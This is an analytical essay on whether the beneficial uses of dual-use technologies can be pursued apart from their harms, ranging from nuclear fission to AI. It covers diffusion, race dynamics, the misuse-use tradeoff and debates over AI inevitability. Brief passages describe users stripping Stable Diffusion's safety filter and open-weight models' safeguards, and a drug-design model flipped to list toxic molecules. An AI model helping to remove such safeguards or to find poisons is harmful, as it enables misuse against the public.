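# Pursuing only the good uses of a dual-use technology: whether benefits and harms can be separated, from nuclear power to AI

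## What separating benefits from harms would mean

Selective pursuit is the policy of developing or permitting a technology only for its beneficial uses. Governments have tried it with nuclear fission, which can be used for both electricity and bombs, and with satellite navigation, encryption, and parts of chemistry and biology. AI companies and governments are now trying it with artificial intelligence. The policy appeals to people who think a technology is too valuable to give up but too dangerous to leave unrestricted. Whether it can work depends on the kind of technology, how fast it spreads, and how hard its holders compete.

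### Four terms

A general-purpose technology has many uses across the economy, keeps improving, and prompts further inventions. The economists Timothy Bresnahan and Manuel Trajtenberg set out those three features in the 1990s. Electricity has all of them: it spread from lighting to nearly every trade, generators and motors improved for decades, and cheap power led to inventions that the builders of the first dynamos never had in view. *AI and the Economy* (2026) applies the same tests to AI, concludes that AI passes, and adds that the largest economic effects of such technologies often come from the secondary inventions. This makes selective pursuit harder, because nobody can list in advance the uses to permit. (The similar phrase "general-purpose AI" means something else. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) reserves it for AI systems that can perform a variety of tasks, so a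 program that only reads X-rays doesn't qualify.)

"Dual use" has a narrow sense and a wide one. In the narrow sense, a dual-use technology has both civilian and military applications. A satellite receiver, for example, can guide a delivery van or a missile. Export law uses this sense. EUR-Lex's *Dual-use export controls*, the official summary of the European Union's rules, defines dual-use items by their civil and military purposes. In *Dual-use, quantum technologies, and responsible innovation*, Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens (2026) report that the earliest use of the term they could find dates from 1993 and concerns weapons of mass destruction. In the wide sense, a dual-use technology can serve good or bad ends, no matter who uses it. *Ethical prompting* gives the example of ammonium nitrate, which is a fertiliser and an ingredient of bombs. *Dual-Use and Trustworthy?* describes a recent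 shift towards the wide sense, as researchers turned to scenarios in which the victims are civilians.

The distinction between military and civilian uses is easily confused with the one between harmful and beneficial uses, but the two don't always match. Ten Holter and Wolf-Bauwens mention a brain scanner for soldiers exposed to blasts, a military use that is hard to call harmful. DeepNude, a civilian application that altered pictures of people to make them look naked, did little but harm. A policy that keeps a technology out of armies may therefore leave most of its bad uses untouched. In *When Intent Isn't Enough*, the bioethicist Williams-Jones objects to both distinctions as too simple, because knowledge moves between sectors and no single actor oversees where it goes.

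Sometimes a good use and a bad use depend on the same capability. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) describes an experiment with MegaSyn, a program that proposes molecules for new drugs and normally gives a lower score to those that look toxic. In 2021 two researchers made it favor toxic molecules by swapping a 1 and a 0 in the code. Within a few hours, on a 2015 MacBook, the program listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules, some of which it predicted would be deadlier than the nerve agent VX. The ability to predict toxicity, which helps the program find safer drugs, also let it find poisons. Making and spreading such a poison would still have taken chemicals, equipment and skill.

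Diffusion is the spread of a capability from its first holders to others, by sale, copying, theft, publication or independent invention. A current example is the lag between closed AI models, which people can use only through the developer's service, and open-weight models, which anyone can download, run and modify. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute, found that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of leading closed models released four to seven months before them. Through most of 2025 the lag was six to ten months.

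The AI policy researcher Toner explains why such gaps close in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. The cost of building the best model keeps rising, but once somebody has reached a given level of performance, the cost of reaching it again falls steeply. The cost of running models falls too. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) cites a more than 280-fold drop, between November 2022 and October 2024, in the price of running a system as good as GPT-3.5, the model behind the first version of ChatGPT. A rule aimed at the most advanced systems can raise its threshold as those systems improve, but a rule aimed at a fixed ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, has to cover more people and machines every year.

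Race dynamics are the pressure on competitors to give up caution because a rival may gain by moving first. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) gives the example of a company that cuts safety testing to release its product sooner. Its competitors do the same to keep up, and all of them end up testing less than they wanted, in roughly the same order as before. This can happen even if nobody is reckless or misjudges the danger. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports how people behaved in a simplified race where they could develop a technology safely or unsafely. Players responded to their opponent's last move, and those who were behind were more likely to choose the unsafe option. A game is weak evidence about firms or governments, but this one suggests that competitors' choices depend on their position in the race as well as their willingness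 to take risks.

### The argument and the reply

The case for selective pursuit runs as follows.

1. The technology is coming, whatever any one country or company does.
2. It has large benefits.
3. People can choose its uses.
4. So the sensible course is to embrace the technology and choose the good uses.

Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, made this argument by comparing AI with nuclear power, which he said the world has seen both destroy and contribute. He said the real question was "what we choose to do with it today" (PMINDIA, *PM's address at India AI Impact Summit 2026*, 2026).

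Critics usually grant premise 2, and many grant premise 1. They dispute premise 3, which can be true for one holder of a technology without being true for the world as a whole. A laboratory can decide what to do with its own invention, but the conclusion follows only if the laboratory can keep to that decision and the decision also binds everyone who later obtains the invention.

Diffusion weakens premise 3 because it increases the number of people who choose how a technology is used. If a hundred groups hold a capability and ninety-nine use it well, the remaining one may still do great damage, whatever the inventor intended. The spread is not always a failure of control, since wide access is often one of the benefits people want. Modi's speech also called for open, shared code so that AI would serve the Global South as well as rich countries. *The Open-Weight Paradox* sees the same equalising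 potential in open-weight models but calls it inseparable from their security risks, because the access that gives a country its independence also lets a user remove the safeguards meant to stop a model from helping with harmful tasks.

Race dynamics undermine premise 3 even when only a few careful parties hold the technology. Each may sincerely prefer to use it only for good, yet find that restraint puts it at too great a disadvantage when a rival shows none. The parties are then free in principle to forgo the harmful uses, but competitive pressure leads them to pursue those uses anyway.

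The evidence for premise 1 can also count against premise 3. A common reason for believing that a technology is coming anyway is that if one developer holds back, another will build it. But then others will have the technology too, and they will be competing. Defenders can answer that states routinely fail to stop inventions but do manage to govern their use. For example, nobody could have prevented the motor car, but most countries have speed limits and driving tests.

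Both objections apply less widely than they may seem to. Diffusion takes time, and some technologies depend on things that are hard to copy. Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* attributes whatever success nuclear controls have had partly to the need for enriched uranium, a physical bottleneck. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that competition does not always reduce safety, since legal liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable products can all favor it. One participant in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, thought the industry could quite easily make the race less intense. Developers have reason to fear an AI accident like the one at the Three Mile Island reactor in 1979, and a similar public reaction, so they might set up a jointly owned insurer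 and use it to police one another.

Even if premise 3 fails for some technology, it does not follow that anyone should refuse it, because premise 1 would still hold and refusal might change little. Toner accepts that dangerous AI capabilities will spread and concludes that society should use the time before then to work on its defences.

### Five means of separation

People who want to make premise 3 true can change the technology itself, limit who may use it, forbid certain purposes and inspect for compliance, give protective users a head start, or choose what gets invented first. Real attempts usually combine several of these.

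Changing the technology means building it so that it does the harmful job badly or not at all. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of OpenAI, which removed violent and sexual images from the data it used to train the image generator DALL-E 2. Drone makers likewise program their machines to hover at the edge of forbidden airspace. With this approach, nobody has to work out who the user is or what the user intends. However, it works only as long as users cannot undo the change. People could run early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion on their own computers and switch off its safety filter by deleting a few lines of code.

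Limiting who may use a technology leaves the technology itself unchanged. Export controls restrict access for countries and companies. AI developers can restrict it for individuals by checking customers against lists of known offenders and by offering closed models, which let developers monitor use and limit or withdraw access. This approach catches people the developer already has reason to suspect. It also excludes some people the developer has no objection to, through price or eligibility rules, and requires users to show their requests to the provider.

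Law can instead forbid particular purposes and leave most of the technology in general use. The Chemical Weapons Convention bans chemical weapons without banning chemistry, though it also restricts some of the ingredients. Much ordinary criminal law works the same way. Anderljung and Hazell see an advantage in acting late, because more of the facts are known. For example, a question about the best way to break into a network might come from a burglar or from the network's own security staff, and the wording doesn't show which. The drawback is that punishment comes too late if the harm is a massacre, which is why there is interest in inspection. How well inspection works depends on distinguishability, meaning how easily an outside observer can tell civilian from military use, and on integration, meaning how widely the technology is used throughout the armed forces and the civilian economy.

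Giving protective users a head start concedes that the capability will spread and tries to use the interval. Toner calls the interval an "adaptation buffer": a period in which people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can repair software, stockpile protective equipment or build up disease monitoring. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, states exactly what a head start has to achieve when a developer lends a model to selected defenders and releases it publicly later. Let $T_P$ be the time the defenders need to put protection in place, $T_S$ the time a sophisticated adversary needs to get an equivalent model by other routes, and $\tau$ the date of public release. The head start works only if

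$$T_P < \min(T_S, \tau).$$

Early access helps only if defenders finish their work before the public release and before an adversary obtains the capability. Suppose the defenders need six months on average, the public release comes after six months, and the adversary takes about 1.05 years on average, which is Commey's baseline. If the defenders' and adversary's waiting times are both random, with a constant chance of ending at any moment, the chance that protection comes first is only a little over one half. Postponing the release indefinitely raises that chance to only about two-thirds, because the adversary may still obtain the capability before the defenders finish.

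The remaining option is to choose what gets invented first. A head start gives some people an existing capability before others, whereas this approach tries to change the order in which capabilities are invented. For example, a government might fund a vaccine against whole families of viruses before it funds research that could make a virus more dangerous. The world would then be ready for the harmful invention when it arrived. This requires that someone can influence the order, which Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil deny in *The future of AI is already written* (2025).

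### The standard of success

An attempt at selective pursuit should count as successful if it leaves less harm than there would have been without it, at an acceptable loss of benefit. It does not have to eliminate all harm, since no policy on any widely used technology would do that. Spam filters, for example, have not ended spam, but few people would call them a failure. Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate by researchers at Microsoft and Google that people would receive 300 times as much spam if firms did not invest in blocking it.

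The test should count lost benefits because nearly every measure against bad uses also hinders good ones. Anderljung and Hazell call this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and propose to estimate it by multiplying two ratios. The value ratio compares the total harm of misuse with the total value of legitimate use. The targetedness ratio compares the measure's effect on misuse with its effect on legitimate use.

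A hypothetical AI service receives 1,000 legitimate requests, each worth one unit of benefit, for every harmful request, which does 100 units of damage. The value ratio is 100/1,000, or 0.1. A filter that stops 90% of harmful requests and wrongly blocks 3% of legitimate ones has a targetedness ratio of 90/3, or 30. The product of the two ratios is 3, because the filter prevents 90 units of harm and loses 30 units of benefit. If the same filter wrongly blocked 10% of legitimate requests, it would lose 100 units of benefit to prevent 90 units of harm, and the product would fall to 0.9. A filter that stops most misuse can therefore still do more harm than good if misuse is rare and the filter blocks many legitimate requests.

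The other half of the test, the comparison with what would have happened otherwise, is harder to apply because nobody observes the alternative. Commey models this comparison for a developer that withholds an AI model while sophisticated adversaries and ordinary defenders look for substitutes. In the baseline, whose figures are illustrative rather than measured, adversaries take about 1.05 years on average to get a substitute and defenders about 1.43, because adversaries can steal, copy or buy one. After one year, an adversary has a 61% chance of holding an equivalent and a defender 50%. Withholding therefore delays the defenders more than the adversaries it is aimed at. Release is not necessarily the better policy, though, because casual wrongdoers who would never have found a substitute gain nearly the whole capability when a model becomes public. Which policy is better may depend on how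 many of them there are.

Enforcement is also demanding. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute, nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and at times military confrontation. In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) expect that controlling what AI developers build and how it spreads will become less feasible as developers multiply. An attempt to separate benefits from harms can therefore work for some years and then fail, but it may still have been worthwhile if people used those years to prepare.

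How much loss is acceptable is a matter of judgement, and those who decide are often not those who bear the loss. Some of the choices are also irreversible. A developer can release a closed model later, but once it has published the weights, it cannot recall the copies. Commey counts this irreversibility against release, separately from the ordinary misuse that follows, and leaves users of Commey's framework to supply the social value of a catastrophe.

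## The argument that AI is inevitable and should be embraced

Politicians often assert that AI is coming anyway, and Barnett and colleagues defend the claim at length. They founded Mechanize, whose stated goal is to automate the whole economy. Dina (2026), in *Google may spend $1.5bn on a 35-person startup*, describes it as a startup that trains AI agents to write software. In their October 2025 essay, Barnett and colleagues argue that physical limits and economic incentives have already largely fixed the future of civilisation. They compare humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay its arrival at the valley floor. They think nobody can confine AI to tools that assist workers, because agents that replace workers will be more useful and so somebody will build them. The only real choice, in their view, is whether to hasten this or leave it to others.

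They sell the technology they call inevitable, and their essay ends by inviting software engineers to apply for jobs. Their most thorough critic, Drago, also has a commercial interest, having co-founded Workshop Labs, which is developing AI models that each serve a single person. Drago's *Technocalvinism* answers the essay claim by claim. Its title refers to John Calvin's doctrine that God decides before birth who will be saved. Drago objects that believing a technology is predestined lets people feel blameless for what they build.

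### Evidence from repeated invention

Barnett and colleagues begin with inventions that more than one person made independently. In 1886, Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France found the same way to smelt aluminium. Frank Whittle in Britain and Hans von Ohain in Germany both had jet engines running by April 1937. In each case, the world would still have had the invention if one of the inventors had died young.

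Scientists often make the same discovery independently. Kelly (2010), in *What Technology Wants*, cites a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, of whom 46% said that others had anticipated their work once or twice and 16% three times or more. Kelly also describes the psychologist Dean Simonton's study of parallel discovery across 1,546 cases. The number of cases with two, three, four or more independent discoverers followed a Poisson distribution, the pattern that rare chance events produce. Kelly concludes that who makes a given discovery is essentially random.

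Under a Poisson pattern, some possible discoveries still go unmade in any given period. If each has on average $\lambda$ independent discoverers in that period, the share that nobody makes is $e^{-\lambda}$. With an average of one, 37% of possible discoveries have no discoverer, 37% have exactly one, and 26% have two or more. Repeated invention is therefore good evidence that individual inventors are replaceable, but weaker evidence that technologies arrive as soon as they can.

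The essay's other evidence comes from societies that had no contact with each other. The Aztecs and the Spanish had been apart for over 10,000 years when they met in 1519, and both had irrigation, currency, street grids and bureaucracies. Kelly makes a more systematic comparison using the archaeologist John Troeng's list of 53 prehistoric inventions that arose separately in Africa, western Eurasia, and a third region of east Asia and Australia. Kelly and a statistician compared the order in which the inventions appeared in each region and found a correlation of 0.93, where 1 would mean an identical order. Adding the Americas, which had 22 of the inventions, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

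That is impressive, but Troeng's list contains only inventions that all three regions made, so it can show that shared inventions come in a similar order but not what proportion of inventions are shared. Drago gives examples of inventions that were not shared. The peoples of Mesoamerica put wheels on toys and built long, straight roads, but never made a cart. The usual explanation is that they had no suitable draught animals, but Drago replies that people can push carts too. The Romans made a concrete that nobody could reproduce for nearly two thousand years.

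Barnett and colleagues could answer that Mexico has wheels now. Drago responds that the wheels came from outside, which is diffusion rather than independent invention, and that a theory which allows any length of delay can never be proved wrong. I think Drago is right about invention, but the reply leaves out that a society without a useful technology may lose to one that has it. If that is why technologies eventually prevail everywhere, competition explains their spread without a fixed order of discovery.

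Even Kelly, who believes in inevitability, limits it to general ideas. Some form of electric light bulb was bound to appear (historians count 23 inventors before Edison), but its shape, materials and voltage were not settled in advance. Kelly's most telling example is the formula for the critical mass that a nuclear chain reaction needs. Six isolated teams derived it during the Second World War, so its discovery may have been inevitable, but what each country did with it was not. Four teams treated it as only theory, two used it in experiments, and one of those two built the bomb.

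The dates of inventions also vary. Kelly quotes a biographer's guess that without Einstein the theory of relativity would have taken at least another ten years. Barnett and colleagues point to a shorter gap in AI. They estimate that the computing power to train a model like GPT-4 became available around 2020, and OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022. Drago replies that the field reached that point early because of choices that the pursuit of profit does not explain. Google published its research on the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and donors funded OpenAI as a nonprofit without expecting a return. Drago thinks such choices brought general AI decades closer. Nobody can check that figure, but even a five-year difference would matter to anyone trying to prepare.

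### Technologies that people have held back

An obvious objection to the essay is that countries have restrained nuclear power and human cloning. Barnett and colleagues answer that nuclear power was easy to restrict because coal, gas and hydroelectric dams can generate electricity at a similar price. They argue that the proper test is whether people can go without a technology that has no good substitute. They cite nuclear weapons, which many countries built despite efforts to stop them, and the failed American attempt to restrict strong encryption in the 1990s. They conclude that people may delay or regulate a technology that offers quick and overwhelming advantages, but cannot give it up.

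Drago notices that the essay's claim narrows. Barnett and colleagues first claim that all technologies emerge almost spontaneously once their prerequisites exist, and later that only those with a decisive advantage are unstoppable. The narrower claim also risks being circular, because if people abandon a technology, a defender can always say that its advantages must have been too small or too slow. Avoiding this would require rating technologies by their expected advantage before looking up their fates, which Barnett and colleagues do not do. The supply of substitutes is not fixed either. Solar power became a competitive alternative to fossil fuels partly because governments paid for it before it was competitive.

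Some of the essay's historical cases show how hard it is to keep a technology from others, not how hard it is to forgo one. Britain wanted to keep its industrial machinery to itself and banned its export in the early 19th century, but smugglers took the designs abroad anyway. Such efforts have not always failed so quickly. China kept silk-making from spreading westward for centuries, although foreigners had good reason to want it.

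Other writers have looked directly for cases of technological restraint. Matthijs Maas, a scholar of AI governance, argues in *Paths Untaken* (2022) that people underestimate how common it is, partly because a technology that nobody pursued is easy to overlook. The researcher Katja Grace lists examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). Two of her examples, along with human cloning, show how much the cases differ.

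In 1974 a group of leading biologists asked colleagues worldwide to put off certain gene-splicing experiments, which combined DNA from different organisms. They held a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, and most of the work then resumed under rules for containing the organisms. The pause lasted well under a year. It shows that researchers can delay a promising technique long enough to agree on safeguards, at least when few laboratories can use it. They never tried to give the technique up, so the pause is not evidence that they could have.

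Vaccines against strep A bacteria were delayed much longer. The US Food and Drug Administration blocked human trials from the 1970s to the 2000s, after an early trial raised fears that a vaccine might cause rheumatic fever, the disease it was supposed to prevent. Grace notes that strep A was killing about 500,000 people a year. A regulator in one country thus helped to delay a very beneficial technology for decades. Penicillin, which treats many strep infections, may have made the delay easier to tolerate. The case is a poor argument for restraint, because people who went without a vaccine were harmed. But it does count against the idea that a large benefit is enough to get a technology developed.

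Barnett and colleagues accept human cloning as a genuine counterexample. Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and many countries have since banned the cloning of people, though there is no binding worldwide treaty. The essay attributes this restraint to cloning's slow rewards. A cloned child takes some twenty years to grow up, and a country might wait many decades for a competitive advantage, so one generation of abstinence is little evidence about technologies with immediate benefits. This is a fair point, since cloning shows only that many countries can leave a feasible technology alone for a generation when the rewards are distant and most people find the idea repugnant.

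None of the three offered a quick and overwhelming advantage, so they don't refute the essay's narrow claim. They do show that delay can be long. The essay treats delay as a minor concession, but a delay of a generation would last longer than large language models have existed.

### Who could do the steering

In using the image of the stream, Barnett and colleagues do not consider that humanity might become better at making joint decisions. States and companies now coordinate badly, and each follows its own incentives. With better treaties, better ways to verify promises, and perhaps AI systems that help with forecasting and negotiation, they might come to choose deliberately among technologies. But such institutions could take a century to develop, and AI may take far less time.

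Some people in the AI industry want the means to slow down. *More than 1,200 AI workers are asking for Washington's help* (Nolan, 2026) reports on a statement asking the US government to help build the tools needed to pace the development of the most advanced AI. The signatories included senior executives at competing companies. People content to race would have no reason to ask for such tools, but the request did not commit the companies to slowing down.

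Critics of the essay also object that small groups, or even individuals, sometimes decide what happens to everyone. In September 1983 a Soviet early-warning system reported incoming American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that it was a false alarm. If he had treated the warning as real, nuclear war might have followed. The critics infer that broad forces cannot settle the future if so much depends on one person's judgement.

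I find this persuasive about how a technology is used, but much less so about whether it is invented. Nuclear missiles existed whatever Petrov decided. When an inventor fails, a rival usually produces the invention within a few years, so the failure makes little lasting difference, but no later decision can undo a nuclear war. Printing also shows that inventing a technology doesn't determine its effects. Chinese printers had movable type about four centuries before Gutenberg, but a script with thousands of characters made it less practical, and it changed China far less than it changed Europe.

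Drago applies the point about small groups to AI researchers. Few people can advance the most capable systems, which is why Meta reportedly offered one researcher more than a billion dollars. If enough of them chose different work, Drago argues, AI would develop differently. The evidence from repeated invention suggests that others would eventually replace them, but that could take years, and in the meantime the researchers doing the work affect what gets built and how carefully.

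### If incentives defeat every attempt to steer

The essay's argument for full automation rests on comparing a vacuum cleaner with a robot that needs no human help. A person with a vacuum cleaner can clean only one room at a time, but a factory can build a thousand robots to clean a thousand rooms. Barnett and colleagues think the same logic applies to virtually every job, so they dismiss the hope of enjoying AI's benefits while keeping human labour valuable.

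That hope is a form of selective pursuit. The essay is therefore hard to use in support of the view that AI is inevitable and that we should embrace it for its good uses. If incentives defeat every attempt to steer technology, they also defeat attempts to permit only its good uses. A government that allows AI for medical research but forbids it for mass surveillance is trying to steer the technology just as much as one that bans it altogether.

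The more plausible view is that incentives are strong but leave some room for choice, so a capability can be inevitable while its date, safeguards and uses remain open. The essay itself allows that delay and regulation may be possible. But on this view, people could do more than hasten the technology or wait for others to build it. They could also require tests before release, restrict some customers, or pay for defences.

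So a supporter of selective pursuit has to rely on the comparison with cars. States govern how cars are used, even though nobody could have stopped their invention. The supporter needs separate evidence that each technology can be governed this way, and the claim that its invention is inevitable doesn't show that it can.

Drago thinks people can steer the design of AI as well. Companies could build systems that make workers more productive, or specialised programs that surpass people in one field, such as AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins. Workers who fear replacement would be a huge market for such tools, and having many customers would bring the makers quick feedback and lower costs. The plan would have to work before many workers lose their incomes, because after that they could not buy much. It also relies on Drago's judgement that assisting tools were more useful than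 autonomous agents in 2025, an advantage that shrinks as agents improve. Drago admits that success is not guaranteed.

### From "inevitable" to "desirable"

Barnett and colleagues conclude the essay by arguing that full automation is good and that people should speed it up. They expect material abundance, cures that greatly extend life, and perhaps an end to chronic pain. They say these benefits will likely far outweigh the downsides.

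Even if that is true, it does not show that faster is better. If automation is coming anyway, so are most of its benefits and harms, and people can affect only when and how it arrives. Let $V(t)$ be the value of a future in which full automation arrives in year $t$. The essay argues that $V(t)$ is greater than the value of a future without automation. To recommend haste, it would have to show that $V(t)$ is greater than, say, $V(t+10)$. Suppose that arrival now is worth 60 units, arrival in ten years is worth 70 because of better safeguards, and no automation is worth 0. Automation is then desirable at either date, but hurrying it loses 10 units.

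The best argument for haste is that, with delay, people alive today will die before the cures arrive. The essay does not weigh this against the safety and preparation that extra years would add. Its call for engineers to hasten the inevitable also assumes that the date can change. Drago mocks this call by recalling that Marx and Calvin also campaigned for things they thought were bound to happen. I don't think the call is inconsistent, since one can believe that an outcome is certain and still want it sooner. But if the date depends on how much effort people put in, they can also delay it by putting in less.

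A technology has a *net benefit* if its total benefits exceed its total harms, and a *selective benefit* if people can have the benefits without the harms. Suppose a technology brings 100 units of benefit and 40 of harm. Its net benefit of 60 is a reason to prefer it to nothing, but doesn't show whether anyone can remove the 40 units of harm. If a safeguard would remove 30 units of harm and 5 of benefit, the net benefit would rise to 85, and it would be foolish to refuse the safeguard just because the net benefit was already positive. Conversely, a technology's benefits may still exceed its harms even if some of those harms can't be separated from it.

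The essay claims net benefit, though Barnett, one of its authors, has also predicted a possible harm. In an article from earlier in 2025, which Drago quotes, Barnett guessed that human wages have a 1 in 3 chance of falling below subsistence within 20 years, and a 2 in 3 chance within 100. Barnett reasoned that if machines can do every task while land, energy or other inputs stay scarce, an additional worker adds very little, and the wage may be too low to live on.

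Mechanize has argued that low wages need not leave people destitute, because they could live on investments, charity and government support, and rich countries already redistribute income on a large scale. Drago doubts that this would last once governments no longer needed their citizens' work, and points to oil states whose rulers grow rich while most people stay poor. Barnett, too, allowed that people might lose their wealth through expropriation or revolution, and that the technology could then be bad for human welfare. Whether full automation is desirable thus depends partly on political decisions about who gets the proceeds. This doesn't strictly contradict the essay's claim that automation is inevitable, because taxing a technology is easier than forgoing it, but its optimism depends on some steering succeeding against the interests of very powerful people.

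### What changed in 2026

In August 2026 Dina reported that Google was discussing a deal with Mechanize worth more than $1.5 billion. By September Google had hired much of the team, and Besiroglu had joined its AI division, Google DeepMind, according to the Chinese news report *谷歌完成对创企Mechanize的人才收购，旨在补齐自家AI编程短板* (新浪网, 2026). Mechanize continued under a new chief executive.

Erdil, who also moved to Google DeepMind, has since discussed the future of AI differently from the essay. *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026) brought him together in November with Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster who thinks humanity will probably lose control of AI within a few years unless companies slow down substantially. Erdil gave around a 20% chance that AI would advance explosively beyond all human experts before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave more than 50%. Erdil also thought it was too early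 to pause. But they agreed that civilisation needs a workable plan, and that antagonising China is unwise if superintelligence will require a global treaty.

Erdil's median date for full automation was 2040. *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* recounts an earlier debate with Barnett, in which Erdil expected AI to take 30 to 35 years or more to drive substantial economic growth, while Barnett expected 10 to 15. Substantial growth and full automation are different milestones, but growth would presumably come first, so Erdil's timeline seems to have shortened.

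Erdil's call for a plan fits the essay's weaker claim that people can delay or regulate a technology even if they cannot forgo it. It is harder to reconcile with the claim that humanity will develop AI in roughly the same way whatever it chooses, because a plan or treaty is useful only if it can change how AI arrives.

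## Civil nuclear power and the bomb

Whether a technology can be governed the way cars are has to be decided case by case. Governments have worked longest on nuclear fission, where they have tried altering the nuclear material, pooling ownership, exchanging promises, restricting exports and sending inspectors.

### Safe and dangerous activities

In January 1946 the US government asked a committee under Dean Acheson, a senior State Department official, how the world might control atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a public power company, led the board of consultants that did most of the work, and Robert Oppenheimer was its leading scientist. *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946) starts from the fact that, for much of their course, peaceful and military work on atomic energy are "interchangeable and interdependent". A country that had promised never to build a bomb could therefore get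 most of the way to one without breaking its promise.

The consultants unanimously rejected relying on inspection alone to enforce the promise. One large enrichment plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to know as much about the work as the people running it. The consultants worried even more about human problems. They doubted that able scientists would want such a dreary policing job, and they expected citizens to resent foreigners asking where they worked. Countries that suspected others of cheating would also have a reason to cheat themselves.

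The Acheson–Lilienthal Report of 1946 sorted nuclear activities by what they made physically possible. It classed an activity as dangerous if it solved one of the three main problems in making a bomb, or could do so after small changes. Those problems were getting the raw material, producing plutonium or uranium-235 in quantity, and turning either into a weapon. Uranium mining, enrichment and plutonium production were therefore dangerous, and the report proposed that an international agency run them. It classed radioactive tracers for medicine and small research reactors as safe for any country or company to have. Power reactors were a marginal case, considered safe if they burned fuel unfit for bombs and had some supervision.

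The scheme was attractive because nobody would have to trust the operator of a safe plant. But safe plants would need fuel from dangerous ones, which would also generate power. The consultants estimated that the agency would end up with about half of all atomic power.

The consultants proposed making reactor fuel unfit for weapons by "denaturing" it, a term borrowed from making industrial alcohol undrinkable. This meant mixing the explosive material with another isotope of the same element, which ordinary chemistry cannot separate from it. They knew that a country could undo this, and guessed that one which seized the fuel of a single power reactor would need two or three years to make a few weapons from it.

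The public overestimated what denaturing could do. The government published the report on 28 March 1946, and in a State Department press release of 9 April, twelve scientists and engineers from the wartime bomb project, including Oppenheimer, corrected this impression. They thought denaturing would help but could not by itself remove the danger of atomic war. Building a plant to reverse it and processing enough material for a significant number of bombs would probably take one to three years. But if a country might already have such a plant, they would not count on even one year. Denaturing was supposed to reduce the need for inspection, but the delay was dependable only if someone was checking for hidden plants.

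The consultants had also warned that the line between safe and dangerous "will not stay fixed". Their scheme was never tested, because Bernard Baruch changed its terms when he presented it to the United Nations, and the Soviet Union rejected the revised version.

### Why fuel-making and bomb-making overlap

Ordinary reactor fuel is still denatured, in a sense. Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need fuel with 3 to 5%, and weapons designers want about 90%. Power-station fuel therefore can't be used as an explosive, and it looks a long way from weapons grade.

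Reactor-grade uranium is much closer to weapons grade than the enrichment percentages suggest. Arms-control analysts usually estimate that enriching uranium to reactor grade takes roughly two-thirds to three-quarters of the effort needed to reach weapons grade, and that enriching it to 20% takes about nine-tenths.

A country that enriches uranium for its power stations has already done most of the work of enriching it for a bomb, and it has the machines and staff to do the rest. Of every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium, about 7 are uranium-235. Raising their share to 3.5% for a power station means removing 800 of the other atoms, which leaves 7 in 200. Raising it to 90% for a bomb then means removing about 192 more. The count is only a rough guide to effort, because real plants also lose some uranium-235.

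Plutonium offers another route to a bomb. Reactors that burn uranium produce some plutonium in their fuel, and a reprocessing plant can recover it to fuel more reactors or to make bombs. The plants that make and recycle fuel therefore worry governments more than the power stations do. Cleary's *Persuading Countries to Forgo Nuclear Fuel-Making* discusses American attempts to separate fuel-making from power generation by contract. In 2009 the United Arab Emirates gave up fuel-making in return for nuclear cooperation, and Taiwan later did the same. Such countries can have nuclear electricity without the means to make bomb material, but they have to rely on others for fuel.

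### Spreading the benefits first

By 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain also had the bomb. In *Atoms for Peace*, US President Eisenhower (1953) told the United Nations that what several nations now knew would "eventually be shared by others, possibly all others". He drew much the same conclusion from this as people who now say that AI is coming anyway and should be put to good use. He proposed that the nuclear powers contribute uranium and other nuclear material to a bank run by a new international agency, which would distribute it for medicine, farming and electricity. These contributions would also reduce military stockpiles. He saw it as a great virtue of the plan that it could start before countries had agreed on worldwide inspection.

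That reversed the order the consultants had wanted in 1946, which put control of the dangerous plants first. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) opened in 1957, but its bank never became important. Suppliers mostly dealt with their customers directly, and the United States declassified much of its reactor knowledge. As a result, many countries acquired reactors and trained scientists before anyone had worked out a general system of checks.

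The system came with the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, whose text appears on the UN disarmament office (UNODA) page *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*. Under the treaty, a country is a nuclear-weapon state only if it exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Those countries promised to negotiate in good faith on disarmament and not to help others get the bomb. All other parties promised not to make or acquire nuclear weapons, and to let the IAEA check the nuclear material in their peaceful programmes.

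In return, Article IV recognises an "inalienable right" to develop nuclear energy for peaceful purposes and commits the parties to the fullest possible exchange of equipment and knowledge. Article III requires that inspections not hamper a country's economic development.

Lilienthal's board had divided nuclear work by activity, but the treaty divides it by purpose, so a country may enrich uranium or recover plutonium if it does so for peaceful ends and under inspection. This is close to the arrangement that the board thought could not provide security. Under Article X, a country may also leave the treaty on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests. North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

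### India's "peaceful" explosion

India never signed the treaty, but it had made a separate commitment to Canada, which agreed in 1955 to supply it with a research reactor, later called CIRUS. The United States provided the heavy water that the reactor needed. According to Abraham and Ramana, the agreement with Canada required India to ensure that the reactor and its products would "be employed for peaceful purposes only". The reactor started up in July 1960 and, according to the Nuclear Museum, made most of the plutonium for the device that India detonated on 18 May 1974 in what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion.

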